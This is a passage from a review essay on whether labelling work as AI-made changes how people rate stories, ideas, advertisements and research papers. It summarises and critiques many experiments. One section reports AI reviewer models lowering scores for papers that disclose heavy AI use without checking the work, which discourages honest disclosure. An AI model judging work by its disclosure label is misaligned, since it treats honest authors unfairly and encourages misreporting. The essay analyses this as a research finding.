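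Studies 4a and 4b, with 423 and 1,280 people, tested whether the AI label gives readers mixed feelings rather than a lower opinion. Readers rated the text's good qualities (P) and bad qualities (N) separately on four-point scales. Ambivalence was defined as (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, so someone who answers 3 to both scores 3, and someone who answers 4 for the good qualities and 1 for the bad ones scores −0.5. In Study 4a, average ambivalence was 1.04 under the human label and 0.97 under the AI label, a difference well within what chance would produce, while appeal fell from 5.68 to 5.18. Study 4b gave the same result.

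### Does it help if a person was involved?

Few writers have a chatbot write a whole story, so the last three experiments tested a milder label that mentions a person using the AI. In Study 5b, 665 people read a ChatGPT story with one of three labels. Its average appeal was 5.76 when it was labeled as written by a person, 5.44 when labeled as written by an AI, and 5.32 when labeled as written by a person using an AI. The last two figures do not differ reliably. In Studies 3b and 5a, which described the AI as a tool that people use, mentioning the human also did not remove the drop in appeal.

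In Study 5c, Raj and colleagues tested whether readers react this way only to ChatGPT's prose. They had 1,572 people each read one of five prize-winning stories from the *Writer's Digest* short story competitions of 2018 to 2022. The average appeal was 4.94 with a human label, 4.58 with an AI label and 4.64 with the label for a person using AI. The label effect on human work, Y(H,A) − Y(H,H), was therefore −0.36, about as large as the effect on ChatGPT's stories. This is evidence against a large interaction like the one in the earlier invented example, where the label lowered ratings of the AI's stories more. The comparison is rough, however, because different people read the two sets of stories in separate experiments.

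Readers' ratings depended far more on the story than on the AI label. Among the five prize-winning stories, the most appealing scored about 2.6 points above the least appealing, while the AI label lowered ratings by 0.39 points once the researchers accounted for which story people had read.

"A person using an AI" is vague, and readers may have assumed that the AI did most of the work. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, gave readers more detail. They first had 407 people write an argumentative essay or a short story of 200 to 250 words. Some wrote alone, some had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, now a very old model) edit and polish their drafts, and some had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions.

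A separate group of 786 people then each rated six of the texts from one to five stars. Li and colleagues truthfully told roughly half of the raters how the writers had used ChatGPT, and told the others nothing. Comparing the two groups measures how disclosure affects ratings of work that people and an AI produced together.

Raters scored both essays and stories lower when told that ChatGPT had drafted them. When told that ChatGPT had only edited the text, they scored stories lower, but there was no detectable drop for essays. Being told that the writer had worked alone did not change their ratings. Raters also disagreed more with one another about AI-drafted essays and AI-edited stories when they knew AI had been used, so writers who disclose such help face less predictable ratings as well as lower ones.

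Li and colleagues also ranked the texts by average rating. When AI use was disclosed, fewer AI-drafted essays ranked in the top 10% and top 20%, but the ranking of stories hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that raters credit an essay's logical structure to the writer until they learn that ChatGPT supplied it, whereas GPT-3.5's stories had a smaller advantage to lose.

Some of the drop in ratings for AI-drafted texts could come from how the texts were grouped. Raters who learned about the AI read six texts of the same type, for example six AI-drafted stories, while the others read a random mixture. AI-drafted texts might have looked better in the mixture because they appeared next to weaker unaided ones. But then unaided texts should have been rated higher when raters read six of them together, and their ratings did not change detectably, so this contrast is unlikely to explain the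 whole drop.

The difference between drafting and editing fits Nakano and colleagues' finding that readers think less of an author as the stated share of AI writing rises. It is also compatible with Study 5b, where readers who were told that someone had used an AI, but not for what, reacted as though the AI had written everything.

### How the conclusion changed

Raj, Berg and Seamans initially found no general penalty for stories labelled as AI-written. In the first of two experiments in their March 2023 preprint, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, 1,383 people read a ChatGPT story of 500 to 600 words about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa. Half the stories were fiction and half were factual. Telling people that ChatGPT, rather than "an author", had written the story made no significant difference to their ratings of creativity, quality or enjoyment.

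The second experiment, which later became Study 1a, used poems. Readers rated them lower under the AI label, by a *d* of 0.14 to 0.18. Raj and colleagues concluded that readers accept AI stories but react against AI writing that imitates human experience, such as first-person poetry. They also saw hints that people who knew AI tools well marked first-person poems down less, and suggested that the reaction might fade as AI became familiar.

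Both ideas were reasonable interpretations of two experiments, but later experiments did not support them. People also rated third-person stories lower when told that AI wrote them, and neither human characters nor an artistic setting reliably increased this penalty. Familiarity with AI tools had no consistent effect. Raj and colleagues withdrew the preprint on June 25, 2024, saying that its findings no longer matched their new data.

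The published article treats the moon landing experiment as a pilot and leaves it out of its count of 16 because half the texts were non-fiction. The researchers say that including it barely changes the overall average. The result is still informative because the experiment had about 690 people under each label, which gave it roughly a 99% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24. The penalty for those particular stories in early 2023 was therefore probably smaller than that, or absent. People may have found ChatGPT too new to resent, or they may care less about who wrote an account of a famous event. The average penalty of 6.2% can include texts whose ratings don't fall when they are labeled as AI-written.

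### A newer study that found no penalty

Todasco and Cesare reached a different conclusion about the two very short stories that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for them. They averaged each reader's ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story into one index from 1 to 7. The results for the 254 readers in their main analysis were:

| Label | Readers | Average index | Standard deviation |
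|---|---|---|---|
| "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" | 77 | 4.72 | 1.28 |
| "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing" | 83 | 4.52 | 1.54 |
| No author line | 94 | 4.37 | 1.40 |

None of the differences is significant, for the index or for any of the four ratings. Todasco and Cesare had expected the stories without an author line to score between the other two, but those stories scored lowest. On these numbers the disclosure effect is slightly positive, since readers rated the story 0.15 points higher when they knew that Claude had written it than when no author was named.

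The AI label lowered ratings by 0.20 points, or about 4%. Dividing this by the typical spread of the ratings, about 1.42 points, gives a *d* of roughly 0.14. This is smaller than Raj and colleagues' 0.24 but in the same direction.

How many readers would it take to detect such a difference? With *n* people in each of two groups, the gap between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in standard deviations. The usual test calls a gap significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

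*n* ≈ 15.7/*d*²

Detecting a *d* of 0.14 with 80% power takes about 800 people per group, ten times as many as Todasco and Cesare had. Even if the true effect were 0.24, they would have needed about 270 per group, and with their sample they had only a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval around their estimate runs from a penalty of about 0.45 to a bonus of about 0.17, so it includes both the penalty Raj and colleagues found and no penalty at all.

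The two studies therefore don't conflict. Todasco and Cesare write in their abstract that AI labels "do not systematically alter average evaluations of short fiction", but 254 readers are too few to establish that. In their discussion, they point out that their experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, and that a small penalty, no effect and a slight benefit all remain possible.

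Their readers also took part more recently. Claude wrote the stories in May 2025, whereas Raj and colleagues and Li and colleagues had finished collecting their data before the end of 2024. People have since become much more used to AI writing, and the writing has improved. Raj and colleagues' evidence that the penalty lasted covers only 15 months, so a decline since then is quite possible. Showing that the penalty had fallen from 0.24 to 0.14 would take well over 1,500 new readers under each label, with stories comparable to the old ones.

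The stories were not comparable. Todasco and Cesare used two short, cheerful pieces, and their labels were more flattering to both authors than "an AI model" and "a participant in a prior study". Calling Claude a specialist in creative writing might have reduced the penalty, although Raj and colleagues' attempts to describe the AI more favorably give little reason to expect that.

### Which readers mark AI work down?

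Todasco and Cesare found signs that the average penalty comes from some people taking off a lot, rather than everyone taking off a little. Readers who rated themselves one standard deviation more positive about AI were 1.17 points more willing to recommend a story labelled as Claude's, but only 0.39 points more willing to recommend one labelled as J. Taylor's.

On average, readers were about 0.3 points less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label. Combined with those two slopes, this implies a penalty of roughly 1.1 points among people one standard deviation less positive about AI than average, and no penalty, or perhaps a small bonus, among people one standard deviation more positive. These figures are rough because they come from so few readers. If the pattern is right, the average penalty depends on how many skeptics are in the sample, so two sound experiments with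 different participants could get different results.

Li and colleagues split raters by confidence in their own writing. When AI's role was disclosed, the more confident half rated AI-drafted essays 0.32 stars lower and AI-drafted stories 0.26 lower. The less confident half gave significantly lower ratings only to the essays, by 0.23 stars. The uncertainty ranges for the two essay effects overlap heavily, so the essays give little evidence that the halves differ. If they do differ, it may be because people who know how hard writing is resent a shortcut more.

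Familiarity with ChatGPT was less consistently related to the penalty. The drop on AI-drafted texts came mainly from raters who knew ChatGPT less well, at 0.39 stars for essays and 0.28 for stories. For stories that ChatGPT had only edited, the drop came mostly from raters who knew it well. Raj and colleagues, with far more participants, found that neither demographics nor familiarity with AI consistently changed the penalty. A person's attitude to AI therefore seems to predict the penalty better than their familiarity with it, but the evidence is mainly one small study that did not assign attitudes at random.

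### Beyond ratings of prose

People may rate a work lower when told that AI made it, but still not avoid it. Abel gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human or AI-generated. Those told it was AI-generated rated its content lower, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. In Raj and colleagues' Study 3c, the AI label did not detectably change whether people gave up a ten-cent bonus to read another story.

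Todasco and Cesare cite a 2023 study by Bellaiche and colleagues as evidence that people rate visual art lower when they believe an AI made it. They also warn that much of the evidence for an AI penalty compares different human and AI works. Raj and colleagues avoided this problem but studied only writing. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, notes that the bias could take a different form in visual art or music, and that people on online research platforms tend to be fairly tech-savvy. The 6.2% average comes from short texts that paid strangers read on a screen, and it may not hold for a painting or a song.

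## Do people rate or choose ideas differently when told that they came from AI?

One might expect an AI label to matter less for ideas than for stories and poems, where it lowers ratings by about 6%. People who rate a story are largely rating its wording, but an idea is a proposal for something new, which people can use without keeping its author's wording. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* gives the example of a design student who suggested a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds away for walking. A manager judging that idea would ask whether people want such a shoe and whether a factory could make it, and the answers don't depend on who thought of it.

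The same study tested how much wording affects how people judge an idea. When the researchers had an AI rewrite people's product ideas in its own style, potential customers were about as willing to buy the products as before.

### Ideas without labels

In that study's main comparison, potential customers said how likely they were to buy products for college students, priced under $50, that either people or GPT-4 had thought of. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to rank among the best 10%, which matters more to a company than the average because it can discard the bad ideas. Customers found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel. None of the study's eight parts varied how ideas were labeled, so the difference in quality comes from the ideas themselves, as long as customers did not know or guess which were GPT-4's.

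Results for novelty vary more. The paper cites a blind evaluation by Joosten and others in which ChatGPT's packaging ideas scored higher than professionals' ideas on both novelty and customer benefit. It also cites a contest for sustainable business ideas, where Boussioux and others found the AI's entries more viable but less novel.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of AI and human research proposals that involved 104 researchers. Raters scored the proposals without knowing their source, and the organizers put them all into the same style so that the wording would not reveal it. The AI's proposals scored higher for novelty, with no detectable difference in feasibility.

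Blind ratings of an idea are still guesses about how it will work in practice. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares human and AI research ideas after people carried them out. Human ideas scored higher for excitement, soundness and effectiveness when the analysis counted each of the 181 reviews separately. But reviews of the same idea are not independent, so it is safer to count each of the 43 ideas once. In that analysis, none of the differences was reliable.

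### Telling judges where the ideas came from

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) directly tested how labels affect people's ratings of ideas. Their "digital twins" are language models that each imitate a particular person, based on that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers collected ideas for smartphone apps that help users live more healthily, 200 from people and 200 from twins. Another 1,174 people each rated the creativity of 20 ideas on a five-point scale, so each idea had about 20 judges in each of three conditions.

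Some judges got no information about the source. Others read that the ideas came either from people or from a language model such as ChatGPT, and that everything they were about to see came from just one of these, but not which. The rest learned the source, and the researchers always told them the truth. Each judge saw only human ideas or only AI ideas. The average ratings were:

| Ideas from | No information | Told that either source was possible | Told the source |
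|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.20 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| AI | 3.32 | 3.25 | 3.30 |

Judges who weren't told the source rated the AI's ideas 0.12 points higher than the human ideas, which is the effect of the ideas' content. Telling judges the source lowered the average rating of the AI ideas by 0.02 points and raised that of the human ideas by 0.02, but neither change was detectable.

The only significant change was the 0.07-point drop for AI ideas among judges who knew that an idea could come from either source. Peng and colleagues interpret this as aversion to AI, but aversion should have made the explicit AI label lower ratings at least as much. Ratings of human ideas also fell slightly in this condition, and the two drops do not differ reliably. The analysis also treats each idea's average rating as independent, although each judge rated 20 ideas. A few harsh judges assigned by chance to the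 same group would lower many averages at once, so the drop is less certain than the test suggests.

The experiment may also understate how much labels matter in other settings. People who rate a series of ideas tend to compare them with one another, and a label doesn't help them do that if every idea has the same one.

### Human favoritism and AI aversion

Peng and colleagues took their three conditions from Zhang and Gosline's *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), an early study of AI-written advertising. ChatGPT-4 and ten professional writers at a large consulting firm wrote advertisements for five products, such as an air fryer, and messages for five campaigns, such as one for recycling. Some texts came from a writer alone and some from ChatGPT alone. For the rest, a writer wrote the final version after seeing ChatGPT's text, or ChatGPT wrote it after seeing a writer's.

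About 1,200 online participants each rated ten texts of one kind, with roughly 100 people for each kind in each condition. They imagined being the client and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Each figure in the table's last column is the average in the first column plus the reported change.

| Who wrote the text | No information | Told the four possibilities | Told the source |
|---|---|---|---|
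| Expert alone | 4.93 | 4.80 | 5.02 |
| Expert, after seeing ChatGPT's text | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.95 |
| ChatGPT, after seeing an expert's text | 5.23 | 5.22 | 5.31 |
| ChatGPT alone | 5.29 | 5.12 | 5.24 |

When people weren't told who wrote the texts, they rated ChatGPT's 0.36 points higher than the experts'. Telling people the source reduced the gap to 0.22, mostly because ratings of the experts' texts rose. The typical amount people would pay for an expert's text also rose, from about $100 to $120, while the amount for ChatGPT's stayed near $125. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favor human work rather than dislike AI work.

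The increase was reliable only for texts that an expert wrote alone. In *Study gauges how people perceive AI-created content*, an article from MIT's business school, Walsh describes it more broadly, as a rise for work "in which humans were involved". But knowing the source did not change satisfaction with texts that an expert had finished after seeing ChatGPT's. Texts that ChatGPT finished after seeing an expert's gained 0.08 points, nearly as much as the 0.09 for texts by experts alone, but the 0.08 estimate was more uncertain and not significant. The experiment therefore can't really show that people reward only purely human work. With 100 people in each group, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and these changes are probably much smaller.

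Favoritism and aversion can produce the same label effect. Suppose an advertisement scores 5.0 with a human label and 4.7 with an AI label. If it scores 4.7 with no label, the human label adds 0.3 and the AI label costs nothing, which is human favoritism. If it scores 5.0 with no label, the AI label takes away 0.3 and the human label adds nothing, which is AI aversion. In the earlier notation:

Y(A,A) − Y(A,H) = [Y(A,A) − Y(A,none)] − [Y(A,H) − Y(A,none)]

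The first bracket is negative if people are averse to AI, and the second is positive if they favor humans. An experiment with only the two labels measures the left side but can't show how much of it comes from each bracket. If people favor humans but aren't averse to AI, a company loses nothing by disclosing that AI wrote its advertisement rather than saying nothing.

The division also depends on what people assume when there is no label. If everyone assumes that a person wrote an unlabeled advertisement, a human label adds no information, and a preference for human work will look like aversion to AI. If everyone assumes that AI wrote it, the same preference will look like favoritism toward human work. As AI writing becomes more common, researchers could therefore see aversion turn into favoritism even if people's attitudes have not changed.

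Zhang and Gosline's human label also described the author as an expert at a leading firm, which might explain their result. They argue against this explanation because people who had read about the experts and the AI, but did not know who wrote each text, did not give higher ratings. But those people could not tell which texts deserved credit for expertise. Peng and colleagues' human label described ordinary online participants and raised ratings by only 0.02, which would make sense if people were rewarding expertise.

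In both experiments, people who knew that AI might be involved, but not whether it was, gave the lowest ratings to purely human work and to purely AI work. Most of these differences are small, and the texts that experts and ChatGPT produced together did not follow the pattern. If the pattern is real, people who don't know whether AI was involved, including many who read unlabelled text today, may give everyone somewhat less credit.

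### Startup ideas and paintings

In *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers*, Magni, Park and Chao (2023) tested whether people rate the same ideas differently depending on who they are told wrote them. They took five startup ideas, including a platform for finding home care for elderly people, from a website that used GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They told 802 people that the ideas came from either an AI or an aspiring entrepreneur. The average creativity rating on a five-point scale was 3.45 with the AI label and 3.43 with the human label.

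The experiment was large enough to have a better than 90% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.24, the average penalty for stories, so it is fairly good evidence that the penalty for these ideas was smaller. People thought the AI had put in less effort, but this did not lower their overall ratings.

Magni and colleagues ran three other experiments. In one, 303 people rated supermarket advertising posters about the same whether they were labelled as made by AI (3.83) or by a human (3.86). In the other two, an AI label lowered ratings of paintings in the style of Aboriginal Australian artists, from 3.65 to 3.43 among 131 students and from 4.27 to 3.84 among 808 online participants. The researchers suggest that the label may matter for art but not for practical things such as posters and business ideas.

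That may be right, but the experiments also differed in which labels each person saw. In both painting experiments, each person saw some works with an AI label and others with a human label, while people who rated posters or startup ideas saw only one kind of label. Seeing both kinds could have made the label matter more. The AI label also took away the authenticity that gives Aboriginal art much of its value, whereas startup ideas don't get their value from authenticity. Having people rate startup ideas with mixed labels would help separate these explanations.

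People sometimes penalize practical things for coming from AI. *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* (2024) reports that an AI label lowered creativity ratings only for highly useful products, and that the effect was stronger among people who felt threatened by generative AI. GPT-3's startup ideas were fairly ordinary, so perhaps they gave such people little reason for resentment.

### When managers know whose idea it is

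Other information about an idea's author might also sway the people who judge it. In *Blinded by the person?*, Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues (2023) tested this inside a large technology company where employees submit business ideas. Thirty-eight innovation managers finished the experiment, each rating 48 ideas from 1 to 7. They saw the proposer's name, unit and location for a random half of the ideas and "N/A" for the rest. The managers believed they were evaluating the ideas for the company as usual.

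Dahlander and colleagues expected managers to favor men and people from their own unit and country, and expected hiding the proposer's identity to remove these biases. They found no such biases. The average rating was 3.35 when managers saw the proposer's details and 3.29 when they did not. The result for gender was imprecise, since hiding the proposer's identity could have had any effect on women's ratings from lowering them by 0.19 points to raising them by 0.41. But they also found no gender bias in an online version with 1,543 people, which used successful crowdfunding ideas under men's and women's names. Other participants, asked to predict the result, overestimated the bias.

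Dahlander and colleagues suggest that people can separate an early idea from its proposer more easily than, say, a job application from the applicant. They also point out that the managers only rated ideas and did not have to reject one to fund another, so biases that are absent from ratings may appear when people have to choose.

All the proposers in that experiment were human, and experiments in which managers judge ideas labelled as AI-made are hard to find. The evidence that labels barely affect how people judge ideas comes from Peng and colleagues, Zhang and Gosline, and Magni and colleagues, who all recruited students or online participants. These participants had nothing at stake, and they rated ideas without having to choose which ones to back.

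### Scientists and AI-generated hypotheses

A large study suggests that scientists can be reluctant to use an idea even when their ratings of it don't show this. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for the open questions in scientists' own recent papers. The scientists then rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue them. The researchers obtained usable ratings from 5,259 scientists.

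Frequently cited scientists rated the hypotheses about the same as less cited ones did, but were less willing to pursue them. Senior scientists may dislike working on a machine's suggestions, or they may have full research programs and little time for anyone's suggestions. Bao and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they did not compare responses to the same hypotheses under different labels.

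Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they found them less novel. How well an idea fits their existing work might therefore matter more than an AI label in whether they pursue it.

### Research papers and AI reviewers

Readers can judge a hypothesis by thinking about it, but they have to trust that the experiments in a research paper happened as described, so the paper's source is evidence about something they can't easily check. Experts may still not mind AI help with the writing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), as summarized in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning experts read abstracts written by people, written by AI, or edited by AI. Experts who knew which was which rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess, much as in the two experiments where people who were left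 guessing gave lower ratings. They also chose the AI-edited version most often. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, decisions to accept an abstract did not depend on whether AI had written it.

Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They tested AI reviewers instead, because conferences increasingly use them. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a leading machine-learning conference that requires such a statement, and replaced only the statement. One version said the authors used no AI, and others said they had AI help with writing, code or the research itself. An "agent" version said AI planned and ran the experiments, analyzed the results and drafted the text while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme version said AI did everything.

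Six models produced 23,652 reviews of the papers. Five are language models, and the sixth, Jev, is a decision model that returns a probability for each possible answer. The table shows how much each statement changed the average rating on a ten-point scale, compared with the claim that the authors had used no AI. The language models gave these ratings without first writing a review, and Jev's figures use the rating with the highest probability. Two models did not review every version.

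| Reviewer | Help with writing | Help with code | Help with research | AI agent did most of the work | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | | | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
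| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | | | −0.48 | −0.52 |

No reviewer detectably penalized papers for AI help, and the data rule out an average penalty larger than about 0.2 points. Every reviewer penalized papers that AI had supposedly produced alone, though for the agent statement only the drops from Jev, Sonnet and Argon were statistically significant. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that people marked down essays that ChatGPT had drafted but not ones it had only edited.

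The papers were identical apart from the statement, so these effects come from the label. But each level of AI use had only one wording. The statement that AI did everything was the only one disclosing AI use that left out that the authors took responsibility for the content, so some of the penalty may be for that omission. The "no AI" statement was false too, since every real statement in the sample mentioned AI in some way.

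Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who doubts an AI's experiments should check the code and data more closely, and that lowering the rating without checking is a bias. A reviewer with no time to check may be right to trust some sources less, but penalizing authors who are honest about using AI also encourages others to understate what AI did.

AI reviewers may still prefer AI's ideas when there is no label. Bao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate hypotheses on a nine-point scale, and both rated the AI-generated ones as more novel than the scientists' own, by 1.1 and 2.3 points respectively. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 research proposals by student teams, about half of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers rated the two groups almost the same, while GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the AI-assisted proposals. The comparison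 is loose because the two groups worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, however, rated people's app ideas above those of other twins.

A small average penalty can matter a lot when only the highest-rated papers are accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers rated highest by a single AI reviewer, then switched one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement. In the settings with a significant penalty, the switch caused 8 to 18% of accepted papers to be rejected, in addition to those rejected when reviewed again with their original statement.

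The figure rose to 77% when the simulated conference used Jev's probability-weighted average rating instead of its most likely rating. The average takes far more distinct values, so many papers sit just above the cutoff, where a small drop is enough to push them below it. If every author disclosed the same use of AI and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change.

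## Does knowing that an example came from AI change the ideas people produce themselves?

Telling people that app or startup ideas came from AI barely changed how they rated the ideas. It might still change what people come up with themselves, for example if they avoid a suggestion because it came from AI.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the alternate uses task. They collected 3,414 ideas from 844 volunteers, most of whom came from a newsletter for creative professionals or a Reddit forum about interesting websites. The volunteers received no money, but they got a report comparing their creativity with that of other people and AI.

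### A chain of ideas

Participants worked on up to five objects: a tire, pants, a shoe, a table and a bottle. For each object, they read six example uses, ranked them by creativity, and then wrote one use of their own. In one condition, all six examples came from people. Two of the six came from ChatGPT in the low-exposure conditions, and more than two did in the high-exposure conditions. At each level of exposure, one condition labeled the ChatGPT examples as AI and the other did not. Each participant saw each of the five conditions at most once, with a different object each time.

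The human examples came from earlier participants in the same condition. The first person in a chain saw only ideas from an older dataset. When there were no AI ideas, the second person saw five of those plus the first person's idea, and by the seventh person all six examples came from earlier people in the chain. Each chain restarted after about 20 people, and the researchers ran seven chains for each pairing of object and condition, 175 in all. People outside the laboratory also build on what others have recently said, and a small influence on one person can add up over many.

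ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, normally answered this task in about 25 words, while people used fewer than five. That difference would have made its answers easy to spot, so Ashkinaze and colleagues asked it for answers of about five words, and its average fell to 4.4. Human answers still varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of 5.0 words against ChatGPT's 1.3, so an alert reader may have noticed that some examples were suspiciously similar in length.

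### Scoring the ideas

The researchers scored the originality of the new ideas from 1 to 5 using a version of GPT-3 that others had trained on human ratings of about 20,000 answers to the same task. No human judges rated the new ideas. The researchers picked these five objects because the model's scores matched human ratings best on them, with correlations of about 0.9.

For the other two measures, they used a language model that turns each idea into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that ideas with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two ideas with embeddings *a* and *b* is

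similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity between two ideas is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The distance between two ideas is 1 minus their similarity. Collective diversity is the median distance over all pairs of ideas in a condition. Adoption is the similarity between a person's idea and the AI example it most resembles. Collective diversity and adoption are both multiplied by 100.

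Using only the closest AI example makes sense because someone who borrows an idea probably borrows only one. If the AI suggested a garden planter and a dog bed, a person who writes "flower pot" probably used the planter, and averaging in the dog bed would hide the borrowing.

### More varied ideas, but no more original

The table compares each condition that included AI ideas with the condition that had none.

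| AI examples | Originality (1 to 5) | Collective diversity (0 to 100) | Cliff's δ for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure, no label | +0.02 | −0.61 | −0.06 |
| Low exposure, AI label | +0.01 | +0.47 | 0.11 |
| High exposure, no label | +0.05 | +0.81 | 0.26 |
| High exposure, AI label | −0.03 | +1.21 | 0.31 |

Originality hardly differed between conditions (*F* = 0.12, *p* = 0.97; *F* is about 1 when the conditions have no effect). Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this null result as high-powered, but the standard error of each difference is about 0.11, so the data are consistent with effects of up to about a quarter of a point in either direction. In a separate comparison, ChatGPT's ideas scored 0.62 points higher than people's, so reading them passed on less than half of that advantage, if any. Labelling made a difference of less than 0.1 points at either level of exposure, too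 small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

High exposure to AI ideas made the collection of human ideas more varied. Cliff's δ is the chance that a diversity score from one condition is higher than a score from another, minus the chance that it is lower. A δ of 0.31 means that the condition with labelled AI ideas had the higher score about 66 times in 100, and a δ of 0.26 means about 63 times in 100.

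When people saw only human examples, the diversity of ideas fell by about 0.4 points with each step along the chain. With high exposure to AI ideas, the trend was about 0.5 points per step higher, whether or not those ideas were labeled, so the ideas no longer converged. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas kept groups from settling on the same few themes.

This seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser's finding that stories written with GPT-4's help were more alike, but the two studies used different comparison groups. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw nobody else's ideas, while the comparison group here read six recent ideas from one another and converged. ChatGPT was not given the ideas in the chain, so its suggestions came from outside the group. Ideas from people outside the group might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test this.

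### Is there an effect of labels on diversity?

Ashkinaze and colleagues report no main effects of disclosure. However, their detailed results show higher diversity with labels than without them, by 0.41 points at high AI exposure and 1.08 points at low exposure. Both differences were statistically significant in their test and about as large as the effect of AI exposure itself.

The results for low exposure are also inconsistent. The main text reports the small gain in diversity (δ = 0.11) in the unlabelled condition, but the detailed results and both alternative measures of diversity show it in the labelled one. The main text probably has the two conditions reversed.

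The *p*-values of about 0.001, for both the AI ideas and their labels, are too small because of how the researchers tested for differences. They drew 50 ideas at random for each object and condition, computed their diversity, repeated this 50 times, and compared conditions across all the draws. Each draw came from the same pool of roughly 100 ideas, so repeating it shows how much the result depends on the draw, but not how much it would change with new participants.

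The effect of exposure has better support because it also appears in the trend along the chains, which the researchers tested without redrawing ideas. In that analysis, labels made almost no difference at high exposure. Seeing many AI ideas seems to have kept people's ideas from converging, and labels probably had little further effect on diversity, or one too small to measure this way.

### Who followed the AI's ideas?

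Adoption scores were higher at high exposure, partly because the AI example closest to a person's idea tends to be closer by chance when more examples are on the screen. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore compared how much adoption rose from low to high exposure with and without labels, rather than interpreting the overall difference. The chance increase is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

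The answer depended on how creative people considered themselves. Before starting, participants rated themselves by completing the sentence "I am more creative than X% of humans" with a slider from 0 to 100. The table shows the rise in adoption that the researchers' model predicts for people with low and high self-ratings.

| Self-rated creativity | Rise without labels | Rise with AI labels | Difference |
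|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +6.0 | −1.7 | 7.8 (*d* = 0.65, *p* = 0.03) |
| High | +5.8 | +7.5 | −1.7 (*d* = −0.14, *p* = 0.59) |

People with low self-ratings followed the AI more when they saw more of its ideas, but only if nobody told them which ideas were the AI's. People with high self-ratings did so whether or not they were told. The researchers suggest that people who trust their own judgment pay less attention to where an idea comes from, and may not be "duped" into adopting AI ideas.

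The evidence that self-rated creativity matters for adoption is fairly strong. The researchers tested 12 combinations of outcome and personal trait, but this one had a *p*-value of about 0.0004, which would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The label's effect on the less confident people is harder to determine. It lowered their adoption by 4.1 points at high exposure and raised it by 3.7 points at low exposure. Neither change was reliable on its own, and the two nearly cancel out, so these people don't seem to have avoided labelled ideas in general. Perhaps a couple of labelled ideas made them curious while many put them off, but the pattern also might not replicate.

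The predictions also apply to fewer people than they seem to. Ashkinaze and colleagues say they are for the lowest and highest tenth of participants by self-rated creativity, but the numbers fit people who put the slider at 10 and at 90. In their model, each extra slider point adds 0.115 to the rise in adoption with labels, so 80 points add 9.2, which is the gap between −1.7 and +7.5. The average answer was 59 with a standard deviation of 24, so a person at 10 is two standard deviations below average. The *d* of 0.65 is therefore an estimate for the few participants who rated their creativity that low, and it assumes that the effect changes linearly down to that rating.

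Self-rated creativity is also not creativity, and it may go along with age, profession or experience with ChatGPT.

### Do people turn to AI for hard objects?

Ashkinaze and colleagues also report that people were more likely to adopt labelled AI ideas when the object was difficult, meaning that people who had seen no AI ideas came up with less original uses for it. Across the five objects, the rank correlation between difficulty and adoption at high exposure was 0.8 when the AI ideas were labelled and 0.3 when they were not.

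With five objects, a rank correlation of 0.8 is easy to get by luck. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

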